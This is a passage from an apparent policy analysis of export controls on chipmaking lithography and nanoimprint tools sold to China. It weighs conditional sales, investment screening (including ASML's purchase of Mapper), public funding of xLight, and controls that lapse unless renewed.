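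Photonics companies often don't need advanced machines. The Dutch manufacturer XIVER bought an ASML PAS 5500, an old DUV model, to make finer structures for photonic devices, according to Evertiq's *XIVER adds ASML DUV lithography to its Eindhoven foundry* (2026). A vendor could sell Chinese photonics firms an imprint machine that aligns layers far too imprecisely to make processors. It could also limit the machine to 200 mm wafers, the size Prinano's photonics customer uses, while advanced fabs use 300 mm.

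These physical limits are more reliable than a buyer's promise. Ball says Chinese firms received ASML's NXT:1980i to make older chips and then stockpiled the machines or moved them to advanced production lines. McGuire lists SMIC sites that are officially for 28 nm chips but appear to be working well below that.

If a vendor did sell a more capable machine, the licence could allow repairs but forbid upgrades and help with new processes. The vendor could stop servicing the machine if the buyer moved it or withheld its operating records. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, argues that tighter limits on sales and an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing DUV machines obsolete within a few years. But such arguments give Chinese buyers a reason to prefer domestic machines from the start.

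Conditional sales would mainly help the smaller vendors, which depend more on optics and photonics than Canon does. Such sales might also do more than the other options to weaken the push for China to build its own tools, because Prinano sells to photonics companies and could lose income to foreign competitors.

A machine that is kept from making processors can still reach the military. Tom's Hardware reports in *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm* that ASML drew criticism for selling old DUV equipment to a Chinese defence firm that develops quantum technology. ASML replied that the equipment was outside the export controls and couldn't make the most advanced chips.

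### Screening investors, and buying the company

Know-how can also leave through investment. Through investment screening, a government can review and block foreign purchases of shares in sensitive companies. According to a post on the chip industry forum SemiWiki, the Russian state technology investor Rusnano put money into the Dutch electron-beam company Mapper from 2012, and in exchange Mapper built a factory in Moscow to make the tiny lenses that focus its beams. A government that checked only who controlled Mapper might have missed the factory.

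Blocking an investor takes nothing away from Chinese fabs, so it should do little to push China to build its own technology. But it can leave a start-up without enough money. If the company then fails, its patents and engineers become available to others, including the buyers the government was worried about.

This nearly happened with Mapper. Van Gerven, in *Pentagon pushed for ASML's acquisition of Mapper*, summarises a Dutch newspaper's reconstruction. The US military first worked with a contractor to save Mapper, but the plan failed and the company went bankrupt in December 2018. Mapper had earlier approached potential Chinese investors, so the Pentagon urged the Dutch government to step in. Mona Keijzer, the state secretary for economic affairs, turned to ASML, which outbid the other interested parties. ASML (2019) announced the deal a month after the bankruptcy, without giving a price,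 and said it would offer jobs to Mapper's research and assembly staff.

ASML's purchase kept Mapper's patents and many of its people in the Netherlands without a public ban that China could protest. It also seems to have ended Mapper's lithography project. ASML thought the market was "one tool a year at most", and Mapper's co-founder now works on electron-beam inspection, according to *Marco Wieland*, an ASML staff profile. That outcome suits a government whose only aim is to protect the EUV chokepoint, but it also removed a possible alternative for chipmakers outside China.

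Buying a company works only when it is small and for sale. This might work for a struggling X-ray start-up, but Canon has no apparent reason to sell its nanoimprint business.

### Public money

The United States is trying to keep another technology in development. In June 2026 it finalised a $150 million award to xLight, the accelerator firm, for a prototype in Albany, New York, according to *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency. According to an earlier NIST announcement, the Commerce Department would receive equity in return. Depending on the terms, a stake might give the government early warning of a foreign offer or some influence over a sale.

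Public money can also attract private investors. xLight was seeking $350 million more in June (Dina, 2026, *xLight EUV bet*), but it still needs a customer. ASML has turned down another accelerator-based light source and is keeping its own laser-driven design, whose power it aims to raise to 1,000 watts (Shilov, 2026, *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*). Without ASML as a customer, the government could end up with a working prototype that nobody buys.

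For nanoimprint, governments could pay for the production experience that Canon might otherwise get from Chinese fabs. Six clusters at $25 million each would cost $150 million and could stamp ten layers on 30,000 wafers a month. Canon would gain a demanding customer, and the allies might gain a cheaper way to make chips. But if this fixed the template problem, the machine would also become much more valuable to China. Funding therefore makes export controls more important, and it might prompt Beijing to back the same technology, much as Japan and Europe started EUV programmes after the Americans did.

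### Controls that lapse unless renewed

A control that expires unless renewed would block the same machines as a ban, but officials would have to keep justifying it. Every few years, they might have to show that nanoimprint could still lead to advanced processors and that China couldn't make an equivalent machine. If chipmakers abandoned the technology, the control would lapse and vendors could sell the machines again.

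Baumgartner's text requires a yearly review and expires after five years. If reviewers decided that certain tools or parts were not chokepoints, they would have to explain why to Congress. But the bill's expiry would not end the controls on nanoimprint, because the entries on the American control list would remain in force. For those controls to expire too, each entry would need its own expiry date.

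The right length for a control is hard to choose when the technology develops this slowly. A three-year control on nanoimprint that began in 2017, when Canon was already placing machines with customers, would have come up for renewal in 2020, 2023 and 2026, and officials still wouldn't have known whether the technology would work for processors. They would probably have renewed it each time, since letting it lapse would have seemed riskier than keeping it.

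An expiry date might slightly weaken the push for China to build its own machines, because investors would be warier of backing Prinano if Canon could return to the market in five years. Chinese chipmakers would probably expect renewal, though, and keep looking for domestic suppliers. The technology might also improve soon after the control lapses. In a similar case, where an ally loosens its controls after the United States has lifted its own, Baumgartner's text would give the US government 60 days to restore the American controls. For nanoimprint, that might be long enough for China to buy the machines it needed.
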